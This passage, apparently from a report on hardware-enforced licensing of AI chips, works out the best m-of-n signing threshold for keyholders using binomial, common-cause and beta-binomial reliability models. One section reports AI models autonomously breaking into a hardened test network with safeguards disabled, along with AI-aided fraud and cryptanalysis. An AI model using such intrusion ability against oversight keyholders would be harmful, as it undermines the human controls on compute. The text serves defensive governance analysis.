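| Hackers secretly use the key | 3% of years | 3 months | Leaked | 0.75% |
| A bribed or coerced keyholder signs for an attacker and refuses others | 0.5% of years | 6 months | Stolen | 0.25% |
| A government order or a dispute stops the keyholder from signing | 3% of years | 3 months | Lost | 0.75% |
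| Outages, closures and misplaced keys | Every year | 15 days in total | Lost | 4% |

Adding the leaked and stolen rows gives p = 1 percent, and adding the lost and stolen rows gives q = 5 percent. The body could soon check most of q, because seven keyholders signing once a week make 364 attempts in the first year. If ordinary absences ran at 8 percent instead of 4, the body would notice within months. All of p comes from the rows for bribery, coercion and hacking, which would remain guesses for decades.

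### How AI changes the rates

Past hacking rates come from a time when serious break-ins required skilled people, who were scarce. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence that this is changing. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

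The models started with network access but no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, one attempt on each of seven keyholders would cost less than $1,200. AISI had spent five months building the test, and the models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is also a reason to be cautious about expert judgment, because the people caught off guard specialize in measuring this ability.

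The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error made protected systems easier for the models to reach than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it can evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

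An attacker who controls a keyholder's office network would not necessarily get a key stored in separate, tamper-resistant hardware, but might gain control of the machine that approves licenses automatically, which would be enough to obtain that keyholder's approval.

AI also helps people with little skill exploit flaws that are already public. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, Springer (2026), who is not a security researcher, describes using $20 of AI tools to reconstruct the order of 1.5 million ballots from election records in the US state of Georgia. It took him a few hours, using a ballot-scanner flaw that researchers had published in 2022. He writes that turning a research paper into a working attack used to take a trained programmer weeks or months, which gave some protection to organizations that were slow to install fixes. A keyholder that takes a month to install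 a fix now has a much larger p than it would have had in 2020. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks are also rising. The NCSC received more in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This count alone doesn't give an attack rate, and some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI's involvement.

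Attackers can also get a signature by persuading a keyholder's staff to provide it. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters invited an employee in Hong Kong to a video call with AI-generated likenesses of his colleagues, and he made the transfers they asked for. Fraudsters could trick a keyholder's staff into signing a wrongful license in the same way, and since the staff would go on signing legitimate ones, the key would count as leaked. AI could also make bribery and blackmail easier to attempt by finding out which officials have debts or secrets, but no public data shows how often such approaches work on people who guard keys.

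An attack on the signature method would bypass the keyholders. In November 2026, Anthropic shared an AI-assisted attack on one family of cryptographic methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack is far from practical against the current standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), but a practical one could compromise every key of that type at once.

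For a licensing body, the main consequence is that older years without an incident count for less. If only the past year reflects what hackers can do now, the seven-member body's record shrinks from 70 keyholder-years to seven, and the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly rate rises from about 4 percent to 35 percent. (The 3/N shortcut would give 43 percent, but it is inaccurate for small N.) The NCSC considers cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

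AISI's results measure what a model can do against one network, not how often attackers try or succeed against real ones, so they don't provide a multiplier for p. Keyholders can also use AI to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. But the body can test how much its choice of m and n depends on the hacking estimate. If break-ins became ten times as frequent, the hacking row in the table would rise from 0.75 to 7.5 percent, and p would rise from 1 percent to nearly 8 percent. If keyholders also found and ended each break-in within nine days instead of three months, p would return to about 1 percent.

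## Calculating m and n when keyholders fail independently

A licensing body can calculate the best threshold exactly from estimates of p, q and the loss ratio if its keyholders fail independently. Independence means that one keyholder being hacked or absent does not change the probability that another is. No real group of institutions is fully independent, so a licensing body should expect more failures than calculated below.

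The calculations use the seven-member body as their example throughout. They keep its expert panel's q of 5 percent but double p from 1 to 2 percent, because the hacking estimate was a guess and break-ins are getting cheaper. The loss ratio is 100.

### The chance of each failure

Suppose the threshold is 4-of-7 and an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each key. The chance that the attacker controls four particular keys and not the other three is 0.02^4 × 0.98^3, or about 1.5 in 10 million. There are 35 ways to pick four keyholders out of seven, so the chance of controlling exactly four keys is 35 times that, or 5.27 in a million. Adding the much smaller chances of controlling five, six or seven keys gives 5.34 in a million.

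For any m and n, with C(n,i) standing for the number of ways to pick i keyholders out of n, the formula is:

Chance of a wrongful license = the sum, for i from m to n, of C(n,i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i)

A blocked license needs at least n−m+1 absences or refusals, which is also four at 4-of-7. The same reasoning gives:

Chance of a blocked license = the sum, for j from n−m+1 to n, of C(n,j) × q^j × (1−q)^(n−j)

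In the example this comes to 1.94 in 10,000. The expected loss is the loss ratio times the chance of a wrongful license, plus the chance of a blocked one. It is measured in units of the harm from one blocked license.

| Threshold | Wrongful licenses per million | Blocked licenses per million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 264 | 6 | 0.0264 |
| 4-of-7 | 5.3 | 194 | 0.0007 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.065 | 3,757 | 0.0038 |

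If the body issues licenses weekly, under 4-of-7 it would be unable to issue them about one week per century, and an attacker could issue one about one week every 3,600 years. Under 5-of-7, the body would miss about one week every five years. Under 3-of-7, an attacker would have enough keys one week every 73 years. These are averages, and bad weeks would cluster because a break-in or an absence can last for months.

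A stolen key raises both risks at once, but this correlation doesn't affect the expected loss, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

### Finding the best m

The body could build this table for every threshold and pick the lowest loss, but a formula gives the answer directly. Raising the threshold from m to m+1 matters in only two situations. If an attacker controls exactly m keys, the higher threshold prevents a wrongful license. If exactly m keyholders are willing to sign, and so exactly n−m are not, it blocks a legitimate one. Writing R for the loss ratio, the body should stay at m when the harm from the extra blocked licenses is at least as large as the harm it would prevent:

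C(n,m) × q^(n−m) × (1−q)^m ≥ R × C(n,m) × p^m × (1−p)^(n−m)

1. Both sides contain C(n,m), so it cancels: q^(n−m) × (1−q)^m ≥ R × p^m × (1−p)^(n−m)
2. Take natural logarithms: (n−m)·ln(q) + m·ln(1−q) ≥ ln(R) + m·ln(p) + (n−m)·ln(1−p)
3. Group the terms by m and n−m: m·ln((1−q)/p) − (n−m)·ln((1−p)/q) ≥ ln(R)
4. Move the part that doesn't depend on m to the right: m·[ln((1−p)/q) + ln((1−q)/p)] ≥ n·ln((1−p)/q) + ln(R)
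5. Divide by the bracket, which is positive as long as p + q is less than 1:

m ≥ [n·ln((1−p)/q) + ln(R)] / [ln((1−p)/q) + ln((1−q)/p)]

The best m is the smallest whole number that satisfies the last line. Each extra required signature prevents more harm than it causes until m reaches that number, and causes more than it prevents after that.

In the example, ln(0.98/0.05) is 2.976, ln(0.95/0.02) is 3.861 and ln(100) is 4.605. The right-hand side is therefore (7 × 2.976 + 4.605) / (2.976 + 3.861), or 3.72, which rounds up to four, so the best threshold is 4-of-7. With the panel's original p of 1 percent, the result is 3.38, which gives the same threshold.

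A chip can check who signed a request but not whether the request is legitimate. Each keyholder signs a legitimate request 95 percent of the time, while an attacker can get that keyholder's signature only 2 percent of the time. A signature is therefore 47.5 times as likely on a legitimate request, and it adds ln(47.5), or 3.86 points, to the request's score. A missing signature is 19.6 times as likely on an attacker's request, so it subtracts 2.98 points. The chip should run if the score is at least ln(100), or 4.61. Four signatures and three missing signatures score 6.52, which is enough. Three signatures and four missing signatures score −0.32, which is not.

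### How far the loss ratio moves the threshold

The loss ratio enters the formula only through its logarithm, so a body can be badly wrong about it and still choose the right m. At these values of p and q, the ratio has to rise 931-fold (47.5 × 19.6) to make one more signature worthwhile:

| Loss ratio | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.0008 to 0.73 | 3-of-7 |
| 0.73 to 676 | 4-of-7 |
| 676 to 629,000 | 5-of-7 |

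Under the harms assumed earlier, the body would use 5-of-7 to replace a keyholder (ratio 10,000), 4-of-7 to change the rules (ratio 100) or renew a large research cluster's license (ratio 200), and 3-of-7 to extend existing rules (ratio 0.2) or renew an ordinary data center's license (ratio 0.01). The research cluster's ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 2,000, but the best threshold is four or five across that range.

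The extreme thresholds some proposals recommend are much harder to justify in this model. Requiring all seven signatures is best only if a wrongful action is more than about 590 million times as harmful as a blocked one. Letting any one of seven states issue a license is best only if a blocked license is more than a million times as harmful as a wrongful one. But Aarne and Petrie, who suggest both rules for different actions, are worried about states deliberately refusing together, which a model of independent failures leaves out. Buterin's 3-of-3 rule is easier to justify, because with three keyholders and the same p and q, unanimity is best at any loss ratio above 115.

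### Origins in reliability theory

Engineers worked on this problem decades before anyone proposed licensing chips. A relay is an electrically operated switch that can fail by staying open when it should close or by staying closed when it should open. If a circuit closes when at least k of its n relays close, a larger k makes the circuit less likely to close when it shouldn't but more likely to stay open when it should close. According to Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976), Barlow, Hunter and Proschan found the best number of redundant units for a system whose units can fail in two ways. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) later described the best k when one kind of failure is worse than the other, but their equation did not give k directly, and they relied on approximations.

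The formula above is equivalent to the one Sah (1990) proved in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*. In his model, a relay that fails to close corresponds to an absent keyholder, and a relay that fails to open corresponds to a keyholder whose key an attacker controls. He points out that the same mathematics applies to a committee that accepts a project when at least k members vote for it, and whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones.

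Sah's version replaces the loss ratio with a number that also accounts for how often each situation arises. The calculation above assumes that an attacker who can obtain a license at a given signing will do so. If attackers would try only once for every ten legitimate requests, the body should use 10 instead of 100. The formula would then give 3.38, and the threshold would still be 4-of-7.

He also works out the edge cases. If the formula gives zero or less, the best m is zero, because licensing does more harm than it prevents, and the chips should run without licenses. If it gives more than n, unanimity is the strictest rule available, and the body should consider adding keyholders. If p + q is more than 1, an attacker is more likely than the body to get a given signature, and only m = 0 or m = n can be best. No sensible body would choose to operate in those conditions, but a war or a prolonged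 cyberattack could create them.

### Choosing n

The formula for m takes n as given. If keyholders fail independently, adding one never raises the lowest achievable loss, so the model alone sets no upper limit on n. To choose n, the body needs either a target for each risk or a penalty for each keyholder.

Suppose the body will accept at most one wrongful license and 100 blocked ones per million. For each n, it finds the smallest m that meets the target for wrongful licenses, then checks whether that m also meets the target for blocked ones. If not, it moves on to the next n.

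| Keyholders | Smallest m that meets the wrongful target | Wrongful per million | Blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 22,593 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.019 | 32,774 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.065 | 3,757 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.17 | 372 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.38 | 33 |

The smallest body that meets both targets has nine keyholders and a threshold of five. The 4-of-7 rule misses both targets, although four is the best threshold for seven keyholders at a loss ratio of 100. Going from five keyholders to six makes blocked licenses more common, because the threshold also has to rise from four to five.

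Factory inspectors choose sample sizes similarly. An inspector tests n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from a handbook by the US standards agency NIST, describes fixing two points on the curve that links a batch's quality to its chance of acceptance, then solving for the n and c that produce them. For a licensing body, the two points are the chance that a legitimate request succeeds when each keyholder signs 95 percent of the time, and the chance that an attacker's request succeeds when the attacker can get each signature 2 percent of the time. Because m and n must be whole numbers, the body will usually overshoot its targets.

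The alternative is to weigh each keyholder's cost against the loss it prevents. Consider a cluster that needs a license every week and loses $50 million in each idle week. At a loss ratio of 100 and the best threshold for each number of keyholders, the expected loss is about $1.9 million a year with seven keyholders. An eighth keyholder reduces this by about $880,000 a year and a ninth by about $830,000, but a tenth reduces it by only $16,000. If running a keyholder costs $500,000 a year, the body should have nine.

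Sah's proof explains why the tenth keyholder adds almost nothing. When the formula gives a whole number, two neighboring thresholds are equally good, and the body could drop one keyholder without any loss. With ten keyholders the formula gives 5.03, very close to a whole number.

If p equals q and the loss ratio is 1, the formula gives n/2, which is a whole number for every even n. Adding a fourth keyholder to a 2-of-3 scheme then doesn't reduce the combined risk. With p and q both at 5 percent, 2-of-3, 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 all have a combined risk of exactly 1.45 percent.

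Eyal found the same pattern in cryptocurrency accounts. When keys can be stolen but not lost or leaked, adding a key reduces the chance of failure only if it makes the total odd. He also found that more keys can make up for less reliable ones. If every key has a 1 percent chance of theft, seven keys that each have a 3 percent chance of loss fail about a tenth as often as three keys that each have a 1 percent chance of loss. A body might therefore do better with seven ordinary institutions than with three excellent ones, if the seven fail independently.

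### Rules that treat keyholders differently

A threshold counts every keyholder equally, but a chip could enforce other rules, such as "keyholder A together with either B or C". There are 18 possible rules for three keys and about 2.4 trillion for seven. Eyal compared every rule for up to five keys. For more than five, Eyal used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to rules and keeps the best.

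He found that 2-of-3 is the best rule for three keys when faults are rare and loss and leakage are about equally likely, which covers a wide range of realistic cases. When loss is much more likely than leakage, 1-of-3 is better, and when leakage is much more likely, 3-of-3 is better.

One of his stranger results is that an owner with two identical keys does best to ignore one if the gap between the chances of loss and leakage is smaller than the chance of theft. For example, if each key has a 2 percent chance of loss, 2 percent of leakage and 1 percent of theft, a single key fails 5 percent of the time. Requiring both keys raises the failure rate to 5.95 percent, as does accepting either one.

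With four keys, Eyal often found that the best rule was to accept either the first three keys together or the fourth key with any one of the others. This is the same as giving the fourth key two votes and the others one each, and requiring three votes. If theft is the only fault and each key has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, this rule fails 0.03 percent of the time, exactly as often as 2-of-3, compared with 0.06 percent for 2-of-4 or 3-of-4. It beats 2-of-3 when there are also small, similar chances of loss and leakage.

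A licensing body with identical keyholders gains nothing from lopsided rules. Eyal counts theft and lockout as one failure when both happen, so his best rules make them coincide as often as possible. If a licensing body adds the two harms instead, the lopsided rule ties with 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 at a loss ratio of 1, and at a ratio of 100 its expected loss is about 30 times that of 3-of-4.

This holds for any number of identical, independent keyholders. The evidence score depends only on how many of them signed, so the best rule must be a threshold. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, a paper in the journal Operations Research that covers relay circuits and juries, gives the more general conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is best.

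When keyholders differ, a simple m-of-n threshold may no longer be the best rule, because their signatures are not equally strong evidence. In Eyal's 2-of-3 example, each key has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a 5 percent chance of leaking, and the rule fails 1.45 percent of the time. If the third key is instead never lost but has a 10 percent chance of leaking, the owner should require it along with either of the others, and the failure rate falls to 1.22 percent. Requiring the third key adds no risk of lockout because it is never lost.

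An automated signing service might fill this role for a licensing body, since it doesn't depend on a person being available but may be easier to hack. Suppose the chips require signatures from four of the seven keyholders and from the service, and an attacker controls the service 10 percent of the time. Wrongful licenses become ten times rarer. But any outage of the service blocks every license, so at a loss ratio of 100, the arrangement beats plain 4-of-7 only if the service is down for less than about four hours a year.

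*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) extends the analysis to larger numbers of credentials, including passwords and fingerprints as well as keys. Its algorithm saves time by starting with the most likely combinations of faults, those with the fewest faults, and ignoring combinations too rare to matter. Mouallem and Eyal found that adding a few easily forgotten passwords to a handful of well-kept keys can make a cryptocurrency wallet fail orders of magnitude less often. But mixing types of credentials doesn't always help. If there are two credentials, one with a 10 percent chance of loss and the other with a 10 percent chance of leakage, no rule that uses both succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, which is no better than using one alone.

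They also proved that no rule is best for all probabilities. For any two different rules, excluding the trivial ones that always or never accept, some combination of faults defeats one but not the other. A body that picks a threshold without estimating p and q is therefore implicitly guessing their values.

### Why the ratio m/n is not enough

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) uses a simpler model that replaces m and n with a single number, τ = m/n, and assumes that 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 are the same rule. Ray and Saraswathi say the two may differ in practice and leave the question to future research.

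The binomial formulas show how large the difference is. The table uses a value of 5 percent for both p and q:

| Threshold | Chance of a wrongful license | Chance of a blocked license |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 4-of-6 | 0.009% | 0.22% |
| 6-of-9 | 0.0001% | 0.06% |

All three rules require two-thirds of the keyholders, but 2-of-3 is about 84 times as likely to be breached as 4-of-6, and it also blocks more licenses.

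Ray and Saraswathi assume that the owner can reach the threshold with probability 1 − (a/2)τ² and the attacker with probability 1 − (b/2)τ². The constants a and b measure how quickly each party's chances fall as the threshold rises. The owner loses everything when locked out, and loses half on average when both parties can reach the threshold, since a coin flip then decides who gets the money. Minimizing the expected loss gives τ = √((b−a)/(ab)). (The proof in their appendix prints an extra 2 in the denominator, but the formula in the main text is correct.)

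The formula is easy to use, but nobody can measure a and b directly, and the assumed curves don't behave like real keys. In their example, Ray and Saraswathi set a to 1 and b to 2.5, which makes the best τ about 0.77. At that threshold, the owner has a 30 percent chance of being unable to reach the money, and the attacker has a 25 percent chance of reaching it. Above a τ of about 0.89, the assumed curve gives the attacker a negative probability.

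They conclude that an owner with better security should choose a higher threshold. They acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, but argue that safer keys reduce the drawbacks of a high threshold. In the binomial model, safer keys have the opposite effect for the seven-member body. If it cut p from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, its best threshold would fall from four to three, because even three keys would then be very hard to steal and a lower threshold blocks fewer licenses.

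The two models disagree because, on Ray and Saraswathi's curves, an attacker is almost sure to reach a low enough threshold however well the owner guards the keys. Better security therefore helps only at high thresholds, whereas in the binomial model it also makes low thresholds safer. The models agree about availability. If the body cut q from 5 percent to 1 percent, the best threshold would rise from four to five.

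Ray and Saraswathi also treat the owner's and attacker's chances of reaching the threshold as independent. They posted a summary, also titled *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, on a Bitcoin developers' forum, where a reader objected that both chances depend on the same keys. Ray and Saraswathi agreed that the two are not strictly independent and called the link an important direction for future work. The assumption affects their result because their loss depends on how often both parties can reach the threshold at once. It would not affect the licensing body's expected loss, which is the sum of the expected harms from the two failures.

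A fixed fraction suits only bodies of a certain size, even as a rule of thumb. Sah showed that when the loss ratio is above 1, the fraction m/n given by the formula falls as n grows. With p at 2 percent, q at 5 percent and a loss ratio of 100, the best thresholds for bodies of three, seven and twenty-one keyholders are 2-of-3, 4-of-7 and 10-of-21. Petrie mentioned a two-thirds rule as an example. For seven keyholders, that rule would mean 5-of-7, which has about five times the expected loss of 4-of-7.

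## Modeling failures that hit several keyholders at once

The formulas for independent keyholders multiply small probabilities. If p is 2 percent, the chance that an attacker controls four particular keyholders is 0.02^4, or 1.6 in 10 million. But if one event can give the attacker all four keys, the chance of losing them is at least the chance of that event. The independence assumption therefore matters more than the exact value of p. Doubling p to 4 percent makes a wrongful license at 4-of-7 about 15 times as likely, while a 1 percent chance that one event gives the attacker four keys makes it nearly 1,900 times as likely.

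Zio (2025) makes the same point for engineers with a system that fails only if all its parallel components fail. If each component independently has a 20 percent chance of failing, fifteen of them reduce the chance of total failure to about 3 in 100 billion. But if they all share a power supply that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the system is about 300,000 times more likely to fail.

In engineering, a common-cause failure is an event that makes several units fail together. Three models of such failures are useful for a licensing body, and they differ in how many keyholders one event can affect. All the examples keep p at 2 percent, q at 5 percent and the loss ratio at 100, as in the independent case.

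### A common shock to one group

Suppose several of the seven keyholders are in the same country, and 1 percent of the time their government secretly orders them to sign whatever it wants. That could mean one three-month order every 25 years. While the order is in force, the government controls all of their keys, and each of the other keyholders is still independently compromised 2 percent of the time. A flaw in a signing device that several keyholders bought from the same vendor would have the same effect.

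If three keyholders share the government, it needs only one more key from the other four to reach the 4-of-7 threshold. The chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 percent. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance of an order gives 0.08 percent. In general, for a shock with probability s that takes a group of g keyholders:

Chance of a wrongful license = s × (chance of at least m−g keys from the other n−g keyholders) + (1−s) × (chance under independence)

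| Keyholders in the group | Chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 | Best threshold | Expected loss at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 0.0005% | 4-of-7 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.004% | 5-of-7 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5-of-7 | 0.0061 |
| 4 | 1% | 6-of-7 | 0.046 |

The shock also raises each group member's p from 2 to 2.98 percent, but that accounts for little of the added risk. If three keyholders had a p of 2.98 percent and failed independently, the chance of a wrongful license would be about 11 in a million, compared with about 780 in a million with the shock.

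Nobody knows how often governments give such orders, so the 1 percent is an assumption, but the best threshold isn't very sensitive to it. With a group of three, 5-of-7 beats 4-of-7 once the order is in force more than about 0.04 percent of the time, or three to four hours a year, and it remains the best threshold up to about 18 percent. A body that suspects three of its keyholders could be subject to the same order can therefore choose 5-of-7 without estimating the risk precisely.

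### When more keyholders stop helping

Under independence, a larger body can always do at least as well as a smaller one. That is no longer true if the new members join an existing group. Starting from seven keyholders, three of whom share a government, the table shows the best threshold after adding one or two more:

| Body | Best threshold | Wrongful licenses per million | Blocked licenses per million | Expected loss |
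|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 keyholders, 3 in the group | 5-of-7 | 23 | 3,757 | 0.0061 |
| 8 keyholders, 4 in the group | 6-of-8 | 23 | 5,788 | 0.0081 |
| 9 keyholders, 5 in the group | 7-of-9 | 23 | 8,361 | 0.0107 |
| 9 keyholders, 3 in the group | 6-of-9 | 1.5 | 643 | 0.0008 |

Each new keyholder from the same country gives the government one more key during a shock, so the threshold has to rise by one. The chance of a wrongful license doesn't change, because the government still needs two more keys from the same four outsiders. But three absences still block every license, and three absences become more common with more keyholders. Paying for two more institutions from the same country therefore leaves the body worse off, whereas adding two from outside that country reduces the expected loss by nearly 90 percent.

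If the body keeps its threshold unchanged, the result can be much worse. If the group has at least m keyholders, the shock alone is enough to produce a wrongful license. A 5-of-9 rule with five keyholders in one country has at least a 1 percent chance of a wrongful license, however well the other four guard their keys.

### The beta factor

The common-shock model requires the body to know who belongs to the group. Reliability engineers often don't know which units share a weakness, so they assume that a fixed share of each unit's failures, called beta, comes from causes that hit every unit at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing the beta-factor model in 1975 and describe it as perhaps the most commonly used across industries.

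For a licensing body, the model splits p into two parts. If beta is 10 percent and p is 2 percent, there is a 0.2 percent chance that an attacker controls all seven keys, and otherwise each keyholder has an independent 1.8 percent chance of being compromised. The chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 is about 0.2 percent, almost 400 times what it would be if all compromises were independent. Raising the threshold hardly helps, because an attacker with seven keys can meet any threshold.

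Rausand and Lundteigen show this with safety equipment that engineers test at regular intervals. Let x be the rate at which each unit fails, multiplied by the time between tests. The average chance that the system is out of action when needed is approximately:

- ((1−β)x)²/3 + βx/2 if there are two units and either is enough
- ((1−β)x)² + βx/2 if there are three units and the system needs two

When x is 0.02 and beta is 10 percent, independent failures contribute three times as much risk in the second system as in the first, but common-cause failures contribute 0.001 in both, which is most of the risk.

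Because the common part is the same at every threshold, it doesn't affect which threshold is best. With a beta of 10 percent, the body's expected loss is about 275 times as high as under independence, but the best threshold is still 4-of-7. Only a lower beta or a lower p would reduce the loss much. The model reasonably describes a flaw in the signature method that all seven keyholders use, but it poorly describes a government order that reaches three of them, where a higher threshold does help.

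Engineers set beta by expert judgment, by checklist or from operating records. Humphreys's 1987 checklist grades eight aspects of a system, including the separation and similarity of its units and the training of its staff. The worst grades on everything give a beta of 30 percent, and the best give 0.1 percent. (Rausand and Lundteigen attach the 0.1 percent to the second-worst grades, but their table of weights gives 7.3 percent there.) The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses 37 yes-or-no questions to set beta between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and between 0.5 and 5 percent for the logic units that process their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of these questions are ambiguous, that the scores are unexplained, and that improving one or two answers often leaves beta unchanged.

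Over Humphreys's full range, the chance of a wrongful license at 4-of-7 runs from about 25 to 6,000 in a million. The right value for keyholders may well lie towards the upper end, because machines share weaknesses by accident, while an attacker who wants four keys will look for a weakness that the keyholders share.

### What nuclear plant records show

The beta factor assumes that a common cause always disables every unit, which is too pessimistic for the equipment it was designed for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants. Analysts read the plants' failure reports and score each event on how badly it damaged each component, how close together in time the failures were, and how likely they were to share a cause. Two analysts review every event, and outside experts check the results.

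The laboratory uses these scores to estimate alpha factors. For a group of a given size, the alpha factors are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reproduces estimates from 1995 to 2005, when the database recorded 321 common-cause events. Only 32 of these disabled a whole group, and 25 of the 32 were in groups of two. For a group of seven, 98.4 percent of failure events involved one unit, 0.45 percent involved four or more, and about 0.02 percent involved all seven.

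These shares can be applied to the licensing body. With p at 2 percent, an average of 0.14 keys are compromised at any moment. The average event affects 1.03 units, so there are 0.136 events in progress on average. If 0.45 percent of them reach at least four keyholders, the chance that a single event has given an attacker enough keys for 4-of-7 is about 0.06 percent. The table compares this with a beta factor of 4.7 percent, which gives each keyholder the same share of common-cause failures:

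| Threshold | Alpha factors | Beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.061% | 0.095% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.026% | 0.095% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.008% | 0.095% |
| 7-of-7 | 0.003% | 0.095% |

If keyholders fail like plant equipment, raising the threshold helps much more than the beta-factor model implies, but far less than it would if they failed independently.

The figures for seven units are less reliable than they look, because only three of the 321 events happened in groups of seven and none of those disabled the whole group. The analysts derived most of the estimate by rescaling events from groups of other sizes. An older edition, based on data from 1980 to 1995, estimated that 1 percent of events disable all seven units, almost 90 times the 0.012 percent in an edition based on data from 1991 to 2007. Common-cause events became rarer over that time, but the analysts also changed a rescaling assumption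 that they had decided was too pessimistic.

According to NRC staff guidance, the uncertainty could also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure and distort decisions. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* describes a 2020 update that uses only the most recent 15 years of data, so that the figures reflect how plants run now. A licensing body will not have 15 years of relevant data or hundreds of similar institutions to collect it from.

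Keyholders are also much less alike than pumps. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) note that common-cause models often assume identical components, and adapt the beta factor to software. A licensing body could similarly set a different beta for each weakness that keyholders might share.

### When everyone's risk rises and falls together

Sometimes keyholder failures cluster without an identifiable group or a single event behind them. For example, a new AI hacking tool might make every keyholder easier to break into for a few months, until they install better defenses. The attacker would still have to break into each one separately, but successful break-ins would be concentrated in those months.

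The beta-binomial model describes this by letting p vary over time. It draws p from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and keyholders then fail independently at whatever p happens to be. (The name has nothing to do with the beta factor.) The model needs only the average p and the correlation ρ between any two keyholders, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always fail together. The two parameters of the distribution are then:

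a = p × (1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

With an average p of 2 percent and a correlation of 0.1, a is 0.18 and b is 8.82. If an attacker already controls k keyholders out of k that the body has checked, the chance that the attacker also controls the next one is (a + k)/(a + b + k). This gives the chance of losing four particular keyholders step by step:

1. The chance that the attacker controls the first keyholder is 0.18/9, or 2 percent.
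2. Given the first, the chance for the second is 1.18/10, or 11.8 percent.
3. Given two, the chance for the third is 2.18/11, or 19.8 percent.
4. Given three, the chance for the fourth is 3.18/12, or 26.5 percent.

The product, which is the chance that four particular keyholders are all compromised, is 1.24 in 10,000, about 775 times the figure under independence. The chance rises with each keyholder because every compromise makes it more likely that this is one of the bad periods. Multiplying the product by 0.343, the chance that the other three are safe, and by the 35 ways to pick four keyholders gives a 0.149 percent chance that exactly four are compromised. The chance that four or more are compromised is 0.19 percent.

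The full formula, in which B is the standard beta function, is:

Chance that an attacker controls exactly k keys = C(n,k) × B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b)

Absences can bunch in the same way. If they also have a correlation of 0.1, the body faces these risks:

| Threshold | Wrongful licenses per million | Blocked licenses per million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 1,901 | 6,698 | 0.197 |
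| 5-of-7 | 412 | 23,863 | 0.065 |
| 6-of-7 | 67 | 76,619 | 0.083 |

The best threshold is now 5-of-7, and its expected loss is about 90 times that of 4-of-7 under independence. Even this fairly low correlation matters more than anything else the body has to estimate. It is also harder to measure than p, because the body would have to observe how often two keyholders fall at the same time, which at these values happens about once in 420 checks of any pair.

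### An experiment on independent mistakes

Keyholders who sign by machine need software to decide which requests to approve. To avoid a shared flaw, a licensing body might have seven teams each write their own program separately. Aviation and railway engineers used this approach, known as N-version programming, in the 1980s. It relies on separate teams making different mistakes.

The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple missile-defense system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on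 the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

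The discrepancy is much larger for bigger groups. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number of inputs on which four or more failed together would be about 0.001, but there were 361. A licensing body that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the chance of losing four keyholders by a much larger factor than the chance of losing two.

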